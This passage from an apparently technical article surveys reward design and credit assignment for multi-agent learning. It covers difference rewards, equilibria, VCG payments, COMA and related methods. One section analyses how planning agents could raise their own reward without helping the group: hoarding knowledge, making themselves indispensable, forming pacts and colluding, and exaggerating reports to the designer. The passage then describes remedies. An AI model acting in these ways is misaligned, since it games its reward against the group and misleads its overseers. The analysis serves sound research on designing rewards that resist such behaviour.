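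The agents' rewards cannot both track G exactly and always sum to G. With both agents on X, removing either one leaves G unchanged, so both difference rewards are 0, but shares of G must sum to 10. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the equal split is the only rule of this kind whose shares always sum to G.

Rewards that divide real money or costs have to add up to the total being divided. A designer of learning programs can set rewards to any numbers, and *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) argues that requiring an exact sum is unwarranted in that case. The Shapley value can cause problems even with real payments. *Compensation Design* (2026) analyses agents that have their own costs and decide whether to take part. If these agents switch, one at a time, to choices that are better for them, the switching always stops when payments are based on marginal contribution, but with Shapley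 payments there may be no combination of non-random choices at which it can stop.

### Rewards designed for the worst case

If rewards don't have to track G or sum to it, the designer can choose them to make the worst equilibrium as good as possible. Paccagnan and colleagues turned this choice into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In a worst-case problem, each agent needs only two options, its choice in the bad equilibrium and its choice in the best arrangement. The program can then describe every site by how many agents use it only in the equilibrium, only in the best arrangement, or in both. For n agents it has n + 1 unknowns, which are the n payments, one for each possible number of agents at a site, and the guarantee.

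For coverage problems with any number of agents, the best payments have a formula. At a site worth 1, each agent receives:

| Agents at the site | Difference reward | Equal split | Optimised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.180 |

The optimised reward is a compromise between the difference reward and the equal split. It gives a newcomer less than half the value of an occupied site, but enough to make it join when the agent already there has somewhere else to go. In both two-agent examples above, agents with this reward reach the best arrangement. The price of anarchy for coverage problems is 1/2 under both the difference reward and the equal split, and 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, under the optimised reward.

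The reward that brings this improvement can also make the best equilibrium worse. If Y in the second example were worth 4 instead of 4.5, an agent there would earn more by moving to X for 4.18, and G would end at 10 instead of 14. The *price of stability* compares the best equilibrium with the best possible G. Difference rewards always have a price of stability of 1, because the best joint action is an equilibrium. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* shows that coverage problems have a trade-off between improving the worst equilibrium and keeping the best one, which agents can avoid only if they have an extra piece of information about the whole system.

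Coverage is the extreme case, because a second agent at a site adds nothing. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, measured how far a problem is from this extreme by its *curvature*:

c = 1 − [w(n) − w(n − 1)] ÷ w(1)

The curvature c is the fraction of an agent's contribution that disappears when everyone else is already at the site. If c is 0, the last agent adds as much as the first, and if c is 1, it adds nothing. Chandan and colleagues proved that suitable rewards guarantee a fraction 1 − c/e of the best possible G, and that no rewards of this kind can guarantee more across all problems with curvature up to c. The guarantee is 63% when c is 1, 82% when c is 0.5 and 100% when c is 0.

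Chandan and colleagues built these rewards by splitting w into simple pieces. In each piece, a fraction c of an agent's contribution counts only for the first k agents, and the rest always counts. Suppose the first agent at a site adds 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. With three agents in total, c is 0.75, and w is two-thirds of the piece with k = 1 plus one-third of the piece with k = 2. They worked out the best reward for each piece and added these rewards in the same proportions as the pieces. The conditions that give the guarantee are sums of terms in w and the reward, so they still hold after the addition. The piece with k = 1 has the weakest guarantee, 1 − c/e, or about 72% in this example.

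For these problems, 1 − c/e is also the best that any efficient central algorithm can guarantee if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. So in the worst case, agents that follow their own rewards can do as well as an efficient central planner. Reaching an equilibrium can take very long in some problems, but it is quick if each agent picks a single site. Paccagnan and Marden also simulated 100 network stations that took turns choosing which of 1,000 data items to store. The stations settled within 11 rounds in all 100,000 runs.

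### Worst cases and typical cases

In another test, Paccagnan and Marden generated 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each chose between two targets. Each vehicle had an 80% chance of acquiring its target. For every problem they searched exhaustively for the worst equilibrium:

| Reward | Guaranteed fraction of the best G | Lowest fraction found |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0.556 | 0.715 |
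| Equal split | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimised reward | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The optimised reward did best here, and not only in the extreme case. But agents don't necessarily end up in the worst equilibrium. Chandan and colleagues let ten vehicles take turns making their best choice in similar random problems, and measured the equilibrium they reached. Of the three rewards tested, the team reward had the lowest minimum but also the highest median, while an optimised reward had the highest minimum. Since perfect maximisers behave the same way under difference rewards as under the team reward, this result is probably the better guide for a designer who cares about ordinary performance. Bad equilibria seem to be more common under rewards that track G, but agents seldom reach them.

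There is also a theoretical reason to think the bounds are pessimistic. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* shows that in the standard worst-case examples for traffic-like congestion games, some agents are exactly indifferent between a good choice and a bad one, and common learning dynamics move away from the bad equilibrium from almost every starting point. Some bad equilibria are stable, though. In the A/B game, an agent that switches away from B on its own loses 6, so small disturbances die out. The same paper found that learners that react too strongly to congestion may never settle, and can do far worse on average than at equilibrium.

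### When agents see less, or need each other more

The 1 − 1/e guarantee for coverage assumes that every agent can see where all the others are. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) studies the case where each agent's reward can depend only on the agents it observes. If even one agent can't observe one other, no choice of rewards guarantees more than half the best G in coverage problems. Difference rewards still guarantee half as long as at least one agent in every pair can observe the other.

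The limit falls further if some agents are blind, meaning that they can't observe other agents but can be observed by them. With three blind agents in a group of ten, no choice of rewards guarantees more than a quarter of the best possible group outcome, and difference rewards reach that limit too. So the advantage of the optimised reward in coverage problems depends on complete information. But in numerical tests on problems where a second agent still adds something, Singh and Brown found that rewards optimised for full observation stayed close to the best achievable after some agents went blind.

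All of these guarantees rely on diminishing returns. If each extra agent adds more than the one before, the group can get stuck on the wrong task. Suppose k agents at a site are worth k² times its value, and ten agents are all at a site of value 1/19. Each agent's difference reward is 1, because removing one agent would lower G by (100 − 81)/19 = 1. An agent that moved alone to a site of value 1 would also get 1, so no agent gains by moving. G is about 5.3, but it would be 100 if all ten moved.

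The equal split has a price of anarchy of 0.1 in this case, compared with 0.053 for the difference reward. Singh and Brown prove that, whatever the agents can observe, no rewards can guarantee more than n/w(n), which is 0.1 here. They also note that if an agent working alone achieves nothing, as in the tightly coupled rover tasks, the guarantee is zero.

### What more capable agents change

A more capable learner needs fewer tries to find its best action, so the group reaches an equilibrium sooner, but that equilibrium can still be a bad one. Two agents at equilibrium B may each know that both would be better off at A, but neither has a reason to move unless it expects the other to move too.

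Agents that occasionally make mistakes can reach a better group outcome than agents that always pick the action with the highest reward. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) notes that many learning rules for potential games end up at the joint action with the highest potential, which under difference rewards is the one with the best G. In one such rule, log-linear learning, agents take turns to choose again, and pick each action with probability proportional to e^(reward/T), so a higher T means more mistakes. With T = 1 in the A/B game, the agents spend about 98% of their time at A in the long run, but getting there can take many turns. Once both are at B, one of them leaves by mistake about once in 400 turns with T = 1, and about once in 160,000 with T = 0.5. With the equal split, the same rule would lead the agents to the highest value of a different potential,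 as when both surveyors choose X.

Agents that can predict or talk to one another might move to A together, since both gain. In some traps, though, one agent would lose by moving to the best arrangement. In the example where the agents get 11 out of a possible 19, agent 1's difference reward is 10 in the bad arrangement and only 9 in the best one. If agent 1 foresees this, it has a reason to get to X first and stay there, even if agent 2 proposes a swap. Under the team reward it would agree to the swap, because its reward would rise from 11 to 19. The two rewards have the same equilibria, but they give different incentives once agents can plan ahead or make agreements.

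## Ways a strategic agent can raise its difference reward without helping the group

The proof that difference rewards are factored compares two actions that one agent could take at one moment, and it relies on the subtracted term being the same for both. But an agent that plans ahead, or has an agreement with another agent, can sometimes lower the subtracted term and so raise its difference reward even if G falls.

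### Hoarding knowledge

Suppose an agent has found a better way to do the group's work. (This example and its numbers are invented.) In the first step, it either shares the method or keeps it to itself. In the second step, the group does the work:

| First step | G in the second step | G without the agent's work | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Agent hoards | 8 | 0 | 8 |

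Sharing leaves the group 2 better off than hoarding, but a difference reward computed step by step, as in the wildfire study, gives the agent 1 for sharing and 8 for hoarding.

Within each step, the reward is still factored. Whatever the agent did earlier, it does best in the second step by working as well as it can. The trouble is that its first action changes the situation in which the second subtraction takes place. Over all steps, the agent's rewards add up to

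Σ_t D_i,t = Σ_t G_t − Σ_t G_t(agent i takes the default action at step t only)

and it can increase this total by making the second sum smaller. Wolpert and Tumer noted the general possibility: a change that raises G, and raises the agent's reward as measured from one moment, can lower that agent's reward as measured from another. Sharing does exactly this.

An agent that cared only about its immediate reward would gain nothing by hoarding, but it would have no reason to share either. The incentive to hoard appears once the agent takes later rewards into account, as the wildfire crews did. In principle, a crew could let a small fire grow so that it could prevent more burning later. The difference reward still outperformed the team reward in that study, so the benefit of clearer feedback outweighed any harm from this incentive. COMA doesn't create the incentive, because it subtracts its baseline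 from the learning signal without changing the agent's objective, as the next section explains.

### Removing the agent from the start

One remedy is to compare the actual history with one in which the agent never took part. Nobody else in the example has the method, so G without the agent is 0 whether it shares or hoards. Its reward is 10 for sharing and 8 for hoarding. If the others could have produced 3 with an older method, the rewards would be 7 and 5. In both cases sharing gives the agent 2 more than hoarding, which matches the difference in G.

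Under this baseline, a wildfire crew would also get credit for cutting a firebreak far ahead of the flames, because the comparison covers the whole fire.

The designer now needs a model of how the whole history would have gone without the agent, including what the other agents would have done. Moghaddasi's simulator replayed one step at a time, but this baseline requires rerunning up to 100 steps for each agent. The feedback is also less precise. The two histories diverge as the other agents respond to different situations, so less of the noise cancels, and the agent can't tell from a single number at the end which of its actions mattered.

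The comparison without the agent also has to start early enough in training. Suppose a designer reruns an episode without one agent but keeps teammates that trained alongside it for thousands of episodes. If that agent always did the hardest part of the job, the others never learned to do it, and the rerun goes badly. This lowers the agent's baseline and so raises its difference reward. Ordinary learning algorithms maximise reward within an episode, so they give an agent no incentive to do this deliberately, but an agent that planned across episodes would have one. Training a separate team without each agent would avoid this, but it would take a very large amount of computation.

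### Effect sets

Wolpert and Tumer proposed a remedy that needs no rerun. An agent's *effect set* contains every part of the history that would change if the agent acted differently, listed as pairs of an agent and a time. The designer replaces all these entries with a fixed value, such as zero, and leaves the rest of the record alone:

D_i = G(actual history) − G(history with agent i's effect set fixed)

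The agent can no longer influence the second term, so the reward is also factored over time. In the hoarding example, the first choice affects what everyone produces in the second step, so the comparison sets all of that output to zero. The rewards are again 10 for sharing and 8 for hoarding.

The altered record may describe something impossible, such as workers who stop producing for no reason. Wolpert and Tumer consider this a strength, because the designer doesn't have to work out how the system would have developed. The designer needs only the actual history, a formula for G that can score altered histories, and a list of which agents the action affects and when.

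A designer who is unsure what belongs in the effect set is safer including too much. Any set that contains the whole effect set gives a factored reward, but fixing more entries removes less of the noise from other agents. If the designer fixes everything, the subtracted term is a constant and the agent learns from the team reward again. If the method matters to only five colleagues in a group of 100, and G is the sum of everyone's output, the other agents' output still cancels.

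Leaving too much out of the effect set can lead an agent to choose an action that hurts the group. Wolpert and Tumer showed this with a version of the bar problem in which each leader had two followers who always attended on the leader's night. In a simple case with two nights, a leader and its followers are worth 1 to the group if they attend on night 1, and 0 if they attend on night 0. Suppose the formula for G also assigns a value of 3 to the impossible combination of the leader on night 0 and its followers on night 1. If the leader's effect set includes its followers, the comparison moves them all to night 0, so the leader gets 1 − 0 = 1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0. If the set leaves the followers out, the comparison moves only the leader, so it gets 1 − 3 = −2 for night 1 and still gets 0 for night 0. It therefore chooses night 0, and the group gets 0 instead of 1.

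In their experiments, Wolpert and Tumer first chose values that made such mistakes as harmful as possible. Averaged over 50 runs, leaders whose sets omitted their followers drove G towards its minimum, and leaders with randomly guessed sets did only slightly better. In another version, a separate program intervened at week 500 and put into each agent's effect set the two agents whose attendance correlated most with that agent's. G then jumped to its best value. With randomly chosen values, the same correction at week 2,000 made G dip temporarily before it reached the optimum.

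These leaders followed the same simple learning rule as the original bar-goers, so a wrong comparison can mislead even learners that don't plan. The leaders had no way to make themselves harder to replace, so the experiments are not evidence of hoarding. Correlation would probably be less reliable if agents had a reason to hide their influence.

Rough effect sets were good enough in some other systems. In the original bar problem, fixing the agent's own attendance was enough, because agents had little effect on one another's later choices. Wolpert and Tumer also report packet-routing simulations in which routers with guessed effect sets achieved significantly higher throughput than routers that always knew the shortest paths.

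### Pacts between agents

An agent that can't lower its own baseline may have a partner who can lower it. In another invented example, each of two agents can make its work depend on the other's, for instance by using a file format that only the other can read. G is 10 if neither does this, 9.5 if one does and 9 if both do. If one agent is missing, the other produces 8 alone, or 0 if its work depends on the missing agent.

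| Whose work depends on the other's | G | Agent 1's difference reward | Agent 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 1's only | 9.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Agent 2's only | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that becomes dependent on its partner raises the partner's difference reward, because the group objective G would fall further without the partner. If both agents do this, their combined difference reward rises from 4 to 18 while G falls by 1.

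But each agent would gain by breaking the pact. If agent 1 makes its work independent again while agent 2 keeps to the pact, agent 1's reward rises from 9 to 9.5. G also rises by 0.5, as factoredness requires. Difference rewards create a potential game, so if agents take turns making changes that raise their own rewards, they return to independence and a G of 10. The pact will therefore last only if both agents can be committed to it or they deal with each other repeatedly.

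Repeated rounds could easily sustain the pact. Suppose each agent keeps to it until the other breaks it, after which both act independently for good. Breaking the pact gains an agent 0.5 once and loses it 7 in every later round, so keeping the pact is better if the chance of another round is always above 1 in 15. Each agent must also be able to notice when its partner defects and respond. The bar-goers saw only their own rewards, so their good results don't show how agents capable of making agreements would behave.

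Factoredness doesn't cover joint changes like this one, so a designer might also require that any change that raises every agent's reward also raises G. The pact violates this requirement. Wolpert and colleagues considered the requirement but rejected it because the equal split in the bar problem meets it and still leads to a very poor result. Agents that act individually may never make the joint change that would help them all. This is a good argument when agents can't make agreements, but when they can, both requirements matter, and the team reward meets both.

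A designer could also compute one difference reward for the pair by removing both agents at once. If the pair is the whole group, removing both leaves nothing, so this reward is 10 without the pact and 9 with it. Wolpert and Tumer describe a similar arrangement, in which agents that influence the same things form a "subworld" and share a reward. But the designer has to know who might collude to use this against pacts, and a group of 100 contains 4,950 possible pairs.

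### When agents have private information

So far the designer has been able to calculate G. In a mixed-motive group, G may depend on facts that only the agents know, such as how much each delivery company would gain from using a charging bay first. Economists' standard solution is the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, whose strengths and weaknesses Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, set out. Each agent reports what every possible outcome would be worth to it. The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest reported total, and each agent pays

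payment_i = (best total for the others if agent i were absent) − (total for the others now)

Suppose the charging bay is worth 10 to robot A and 8 to robot B. Robot A gets the bay and pays the value B loses, 8 − 0 = 8, so A gains 2. That gain equals G minus the best G the others could achieve without A, so it is a difference reward in which the others *re-optimise* when A leaves, switching to whatever is then best for them. The usual D_i keeps everyone else's behaviour fixed, so B would stay outside an empty bay and A's difference reward would be 10.

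Re-optimising the allocation without an agent when calculating its payment removes its incentive to lie. Suppose the bay is worth 5 to A and 8 to B, but A claims 9 and gets it. If the payment assumed that B would stay outside even without A, A would pay nothing and gain 5 from the lie, although G would fall from 8 to 5. Under VCG, the payment assumes that B would take the bay, so A has to pay 8 for something worth 5.

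Whatever an agent reports, its gain is its own true value for the chosen outcome plus the others' reported values, minus a term it can't influence. An honest report makes the mechanism choose the outcome where this sum is highest, so honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others report. Ausubel and Milgrom also cite theorems showing that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism based on direct reports that makes honesty always best, always selects the best outcome and charges losers nothing.

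The guarantee covers only agents acting alone, so collusion can defeat it here too. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two radio licences. Bidder 1 would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while bidders 2 and 3 would each pay $0.5 billion for one licence. With honest bids, bidder 1 wins both. But if bidders 2 and 3 each bid $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing. Bidder 2 pays nothing because bidder 3's inflated bid keeps the others' best reported total at $2 billion whether or not bidder 2 takes part, and the same holds for bidder 3 with the roles swapped. The true value of the outcome falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

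This pact gives its members less reason to cheat than the one in the table above. Bidder 2 has nothing to gain by defecting, because if it went back to bidding honestly while bidder 3 kept its promise, it would still win a licence for free. Bidder 3 does run a risk, since it would then have to pay $1.5 billion. A single bidder who wanted both licences could avoid that risk by entering under two names, which should be easy for software agents unless someone verifies their identities.

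Losing bidders can't profit in this way if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. If bidder 1 would also pay $1 billion for one licence, bidders 2 and 3 would each have to pay $1 billion for a licence worth half that to them. Both pacts exploit things that are worth much more together than apart. If G had diminishing returns, the two agents' difference rewards in the earlier pact could total at most 9.

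A ring that includes the rightful winner can still reduce what it pays. If B agrees not to bid for the charging bay, A gets it for nothing. The seller loses money, but G doesn't fall because A still gets the bay. B can't profit by breaking the agreement, because it would have to pay 10 to outbid A for something worth 8. *Bidder collusion* (2006) shows that when the winner pays the second-highest bid, as here, a ring can eliminate competition among its members even if it can't control their bids. Such a ring can't do this when the winner pays its own bid. The paper also notes that case law has many examples of bidders suppressing competition, so rings do form among people. The theorems describe what learning agents could gain from a ring, but not whether they would learn to form one.

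### Payments that count effects on the future

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend VCG to agents that receive new private information over time. In each period the agents report what they know, a planner chooses the best action for the group, and each agent pays for the effect of its presence on the others, both now and later. Rearranging their formula, agent i's net reward for period t is

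reward_i,t = G_t + δ·W_-i(t+1) − W_-i(t)

Here W_-i is the most the other agents could achieve from that point on without agent i, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one.

In an example with a discount factor δ of 0.9, three agents each need a shared machine for one period, for tasks worth 10, 6 and 2. The agent with the most valuable task goes first and delays the others by one period. The other two would together get 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8 without it but get 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.02 with it, so it pays the difference of 0.78. In a one-off auction for a single slot, it would have paid 6.

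The same formula removes the incentive to hoard. If δ is 1, sharing raises what the others could achieve alone from 0 to 9, so the agent gets 9 when it shares. In the second step it gets 10 − 9 = 1, for a total of 10. An agent that hoards gets 0 and then 8. These totals match the rewards calculated by removing the agent at the start, because each W_-i added at the end of one period is subtracted at the beginning of the next, so only the first one remains. Errors in estimating W_-i also cancel, as long as the designer uses the same estimate both times.

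Bergemann and Välimäki proved that if the others report honestly, an agent does best to report honestly in every period, whatever has happened before and whatever the others currently know, and never gains by leaving. The proof assumes that the agents' information is statistically independent and that everyone knows how each agent's situation responds to the planner's actions. Agents that observe the same world will often violate the independence assumption. The planner also chooses the actions, whereas the agent in the hoarding example decides for itself whether to share. Bergemann and Välimäki cite work by Athey and Segal (2007) that allows for hidden actions as well as hidden information.

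### Honesty in agents that a designer has built

Wolpert and Tumer claimed in 1999 that designers who control an agent's "psychology" need no honesty mechanisms. They are right about private preferences, because a robot has no hidden valuation of the charging bay to lie about if the designer wrote its reward. If that reward is also factored over the whole history, and the designer measures G independently, withholding useful information lowers both the robot's reward and G.

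But agents built by one designer can still know things the designer doesn't. The agent in the hoarding example has no private wishes and withholds the method only because of the reward it was given. Agents may also have a reason to lie if the designer uses their reports to calculate G. A rover rewarded for every sample it claims to have collected can gain by exaggerating, even if the formula for its difference reward is correct.

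The claim also assumes that an agent ends up pursuing the reward it was trained on. A designer chooses that reward directly but shapes the agent's "psychology" only through training. Wolpert and Tumer's bar experiments did not test the claim, because their agents sent no reports that could have been false.

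## Counterfactual credit during training

A difference reward changes what an agent aims for over time, which created the incentive to hoard a better method. A designer can avoid this by giving every agent the team reward and moving the counterfactual comparison into the learning rule. The comparison then affects how an agent learns from an outcome, but not which outcomes are best for it.

### Policy gradients, baselines and critics

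A policy-gradient method uses a policy that gives each action a probability. The probabilities depend on adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the agent acts for a whole episode, and the program then adjusts the parameters once for each action taken:

change in parameters = α · R_t · ∇log π(a_t)

Here R_t is the total reward from that step to the end, α is a small step size, and π(a_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. On average, these changes raise the expected total reward. But a single change is very noisy because R_t depends on everything that happens until the episode ends (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

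Subtracting a *baseline* from R_t reduces the noise. Suppose an agent picks A or B with equal probability, and A leads to a total reward of 101 and B to 100. If one parameter sets the log-odds of A, ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Ignoring α, the update is 50.5 after A and −50 after B, which averages 0.25. With a baseline of 100.5, the update is 0.25 after either action. The average is the same, but the agent no longer needs thousands of tries to find it. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) showed that such a baseline changes the variance of the updates without adding bias.

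Many methods also train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the total reward still to come, and use its prediction in place of the noisy R_t. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the agents won't have when they act, such as the full state of the world and everyone's actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes this approach as the most common in multi-agent learning.

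### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, combined a central critic with a separate baseline for each agent, and called the method COMA. The critic estimates Q(s, z), the total team reward to expect if the agents take joint action z in state s and then follow their current policies. The learning signal for agent i is its *advantage*:

A_i = Q(s, z) − Σ_a π_i(a)·Q(s, z_-i, a)

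The subtracted term is the *counterfactual baseline*. It averages the critic's estimates over agent i's possible actions, weighted by the agent's own policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The resulting difference has the same form as the aristocrat utility, with a long-run value in place of a one-step G.

Suppose a soldier in a computer game has three options, and the critic assigns them the values below (the numbers are invented). The last two columns show the same situation when a teammate has made a mistake that lowers the team's reward by 5.

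| Soldier's action | Probability | Value | Advantage | Value after teammate's mistake | Advantage after teammate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy its teammates are shooting | 0.5 | 12 | 3.2 | 7 | 3.2 |
| Shoot a different enemy | 0.3 | 8 | −0.8 | 3 | −0.8 |
| Retreat | 0.2 | 2 | −6.8 | −3 | −6.8 |

The baseline is 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.8, so the first action has an advantage of 12 − 8.8 = 3.2. After the mistake, the baseline falls to 3.8 and the advantages stay the same.

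An ordinary baseline is the average value of the state over all agents' actions. If the teammate makes this mistake one time in ten, that average is 8.3. When the mistake happens, the soldier's best action gets a signal of 7 − 8.3 = −1.3, so the teammate's mistake makes the soldier less likely to repeat a good choice.

To evaluate one agent, COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and returns a value for each action that agent could take. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs only ten outputs. A critic with a separate output for every joint action would need 100,000, which would be impractical. One pass through COMA's network gives both the value of the chosen action and the baseline.

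### Why the baseline leaves the goal unchanged

Call the baseline b. It depends on the state, on the other agents' actions and on agent i's policy, but not on which action agent i happened to pick. Its average contribution to the update is therefore, apart from the minus sign,

Σ_a π_i(a)·∇log π_i(a)·b = b·Σ_a ∇π_i(a) = b·∇Σ_a π_i(a) = b·∇1 = 0

The first step uses the fact that ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. The last steps use the fact that the probabilities always sum to 1, so any changes to them sum to 0. The baseline therefore has zero effect on average, and the average update is the gradient of the team's expected reward. Because this holds for any policy, it also avoids the circularity of the aristocrat utility.

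By the same argument, COMA gives an agent no reason to make itself indispensable. In the hoarding example, sharing leads to a team reward of 10 and hoarding to 8. An agent that does each half the time has a baseline of 9, so its advantage is 1 for sharing and −1 for hoarding. Hoarding would lower the comparison term in the second step, but COMA credits the first action only for the team's later reward, not for how the agent compares with its alternatives at the later step.

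An error in b has no effect on average, but an error in the critic's value for the chosen action can push the policy the wrong way. Foerster and colleagues prove convergence only to a local optimum, and only if the critic meets certain conditions and the policies change slowly enough. In the A/B game from the section on equilibria, two agents that both usually choose B would still learn to avoid A, because A has a negative advantage while the partner keeps choosing B.

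### The StarCraft tests

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where a separate policy controlled each unit. Each unit could see only as far as its weapons reached. All units received the same reward, based on damage dealt and taken, with bonuses for kills and winning. The game can't return to an earlier moment and replay it, so a designer can't compute difference rewards by simulation.

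The table gives average win percentages over 35 training runs. Under the hand-written rule, each unit ran into range and joined in attacking one enemy at a time.

| Battle | COMA | Same kind of critic, ordinary baseline | Central critic of states only | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 67 | 63 | 66 |
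| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 36 | 27 | 63 |

The second column shows the effect of the counterfactual baseline alone, which added between 4 and 10 percentage points. COMA was ahead in all four battles, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for these two methods overlap in every battle except the one with wraiths. Centralizing the critic mattered more in some battles. With three marines, it accounted for 27 points of COMA's 31-point lead over separate critics.

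In the mixed battle, the hand-written rule's win rate was 16 percentage points higher than COMA's average. COMA's best agents there won 65% of the time, while the best published central controller, which could see the whole battlefield, won 90%.

### When the critic is wrong

Later comparisons were less favourable to COMA. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with teams of three to eight agents. In one task, where rovers had to spread out over landmarks, COMA learned good policies with three rovers but struggled with larger teams. In the other, predators earned a team bonus whenever one of them was within a cell of a randomly moving prey. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that used plain REINFORCE on the team reward, without a critic.

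Castellini and colleagues attribute the problem to the critic, which learns partly from its own estimates of future rewards (*bootstrapping*), so its targets shift as those estimates change. The counterfactual baseline also needs accurate values for actions that the agents rarely take, and the critic has little data on those. They measured the critic's errors and found that it overestimated most values in the rover task and underestimated them in the predator task.

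These tests may understate what COMA can do. Castellini and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they tuned every method's learning rates on teams of three, then reused those rates for larger teams. Foerster and colleagues, by contrast, had found that exploration, not the central critic, was the bottleneck to scaling in StarCraft.

### Dr.Reinforce

The rival method, *Dr.Reinforce*, needs no critic because it makes the comparison on the reward itself. At each step it computes the agent's aristocrat utility, with the agent's current policy as the weights. It then uses the sum of these utilities from step t onwards in place of R_t:

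ΔR_t = AU_t + γ·AU_t+1 + γ²·AU_t+2 + …

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If the designer has no formula for G, a network can learn to predict it from the state and the joint action. This is easier than training COMA's critic, because the network learns from rewards that have already occurred rather than from its own forecasts.

Dr.Reinforce learned good policies at every team size when it used the exact formula. The version with a learned reward network beat COMA in the larger teams on both tasks, but fell short of the exact version with many rovers.

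Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that the method follows the gradient of the team's total reward. It repeats the COMA argument, but the quantity they subtract now includes averages from later steps as well as from step t. They take this quantity outside the sum over the agent's action at step t, which is valid only if that action doesn't affect it. In most tasks it does, because the later averages depend on later states, which depend on that action.

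The formula implies that an agent's aristocrat utility, averaged over its own policy, is zero in any state. The later terms therefore add nothing on average, whatever state the action at step t leads to, and the expected update reflects only the immediate reward. In the hoarding example, the agent would learn neither to hoard nor to share, because neither choice brings any reward in the first step. With a learned reward network, the later terms average to the network's error, so the updates can also favour states where the network underestimates G.

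Neither test task was likely to expose this problem. A rover that steps towards an uncovered landmark usually raises the team's reward at once. A predator far from the prey earns nothing for approaching, but it observes relative positions, so what it learns close to the prey probably carries over to longer distances. A corrected version would subtract only the average for the current step and keep the team's full reward for later steps, which would make its updates correct on average but noisier.

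### Splitting a learned value between agents

In *value decomposition*, Amato's other main family of methods, each agent learns a value for each of its own actions and picks the action with the highest value, so it needs no separate policy network. During training, the program combines the values of the chosen actions to predict the team's total reward, then adjusts them to reduce the prediction error. VDN, the method Sunehag and colleagues used, combines the values by adding them.

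A sum of one number per agent can't represent every G. In the A/B game, the two matching outcomes are worth 10 and 6, and the two mismatches are worth 0. A sum would require the two matches to have the same total as the two mismatches, but the totals are 16 and 0. When both agents try A and B equally often, the closest fit is 6 for two As, 4 for a mismatch and 2 for two Bs. These values are wrong, but they still lead both agents to choose A, which is best. If each agent picks A less than 37.5% of the time while exploring, the fitted values are higher for B. An agent acting alone would prefer B below the same threshold.

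A later method, QMIX, allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the predicted total. This covers many more cases, but the A/B game requires each agent's ranking of its own actions to depend on what its partner does at the same moment, and QMIX still doesn't allow that.

### Shaping that preserves equilibria

Another way to speed up learning is to add rewards for progress, but these can change an agent's aim, as the bonus for touching the ball did for the soccer agent. *Potential-based shaping* prevents this by making the agent pay the bonus back. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns an extra

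F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If possession of the ball has a potential of 1 and γ is 1, the agent earns 1 when it gets the ball and loses 1 when it gives the ball up, so going round in a loop earns nothing. Over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is always 0, the agent can't change this difference, so its best policy stays the same.

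The result also holds for groups, even if each agent has a different potential. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2011 theorem that such shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium and creates no new ones. The theorem also states that no other form of added reward that depends on the states before and after a move is guaranteed to do this in every game.

This guarantee means that potential-based shaping can't resolve a social dilemma. In the five-agent contribution game, a flat bonus of 0.7 made contributing worthwhile. If the bonus came from a potential, the agent would lose the 0.7 when the game ended, and contributing would again leave it 0.6 worse off. The only equilibrium would still be for nobody to contribute. In a team, shaping also preserves bad equilibria, such as both agents choosing B, although it may change which equilibrium the learners reach.

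### Spreading one reward over steps and agents

Some tasks pay the team only at the end of an episode, so agents need to know which steps mattered as well as which agents did. TAR² uses a neural network to divide the final reward R along both dimensions:

r_i,t = (agent i's share of step t) × (step t's share of the episode) × R

If the team's reward R is 100, a step's share is 0.2 and an agent's share of that step is 0.5, the agent is credited with 10. The steps' shares sum to 1, and so do the agents' shares of each step, so the credits add up to exactly R. The network is given the outcome of the episode and learns by predicting credits that add up to the true reward. It also learns to predict each agent's actions, which helps it represent cause and effect.

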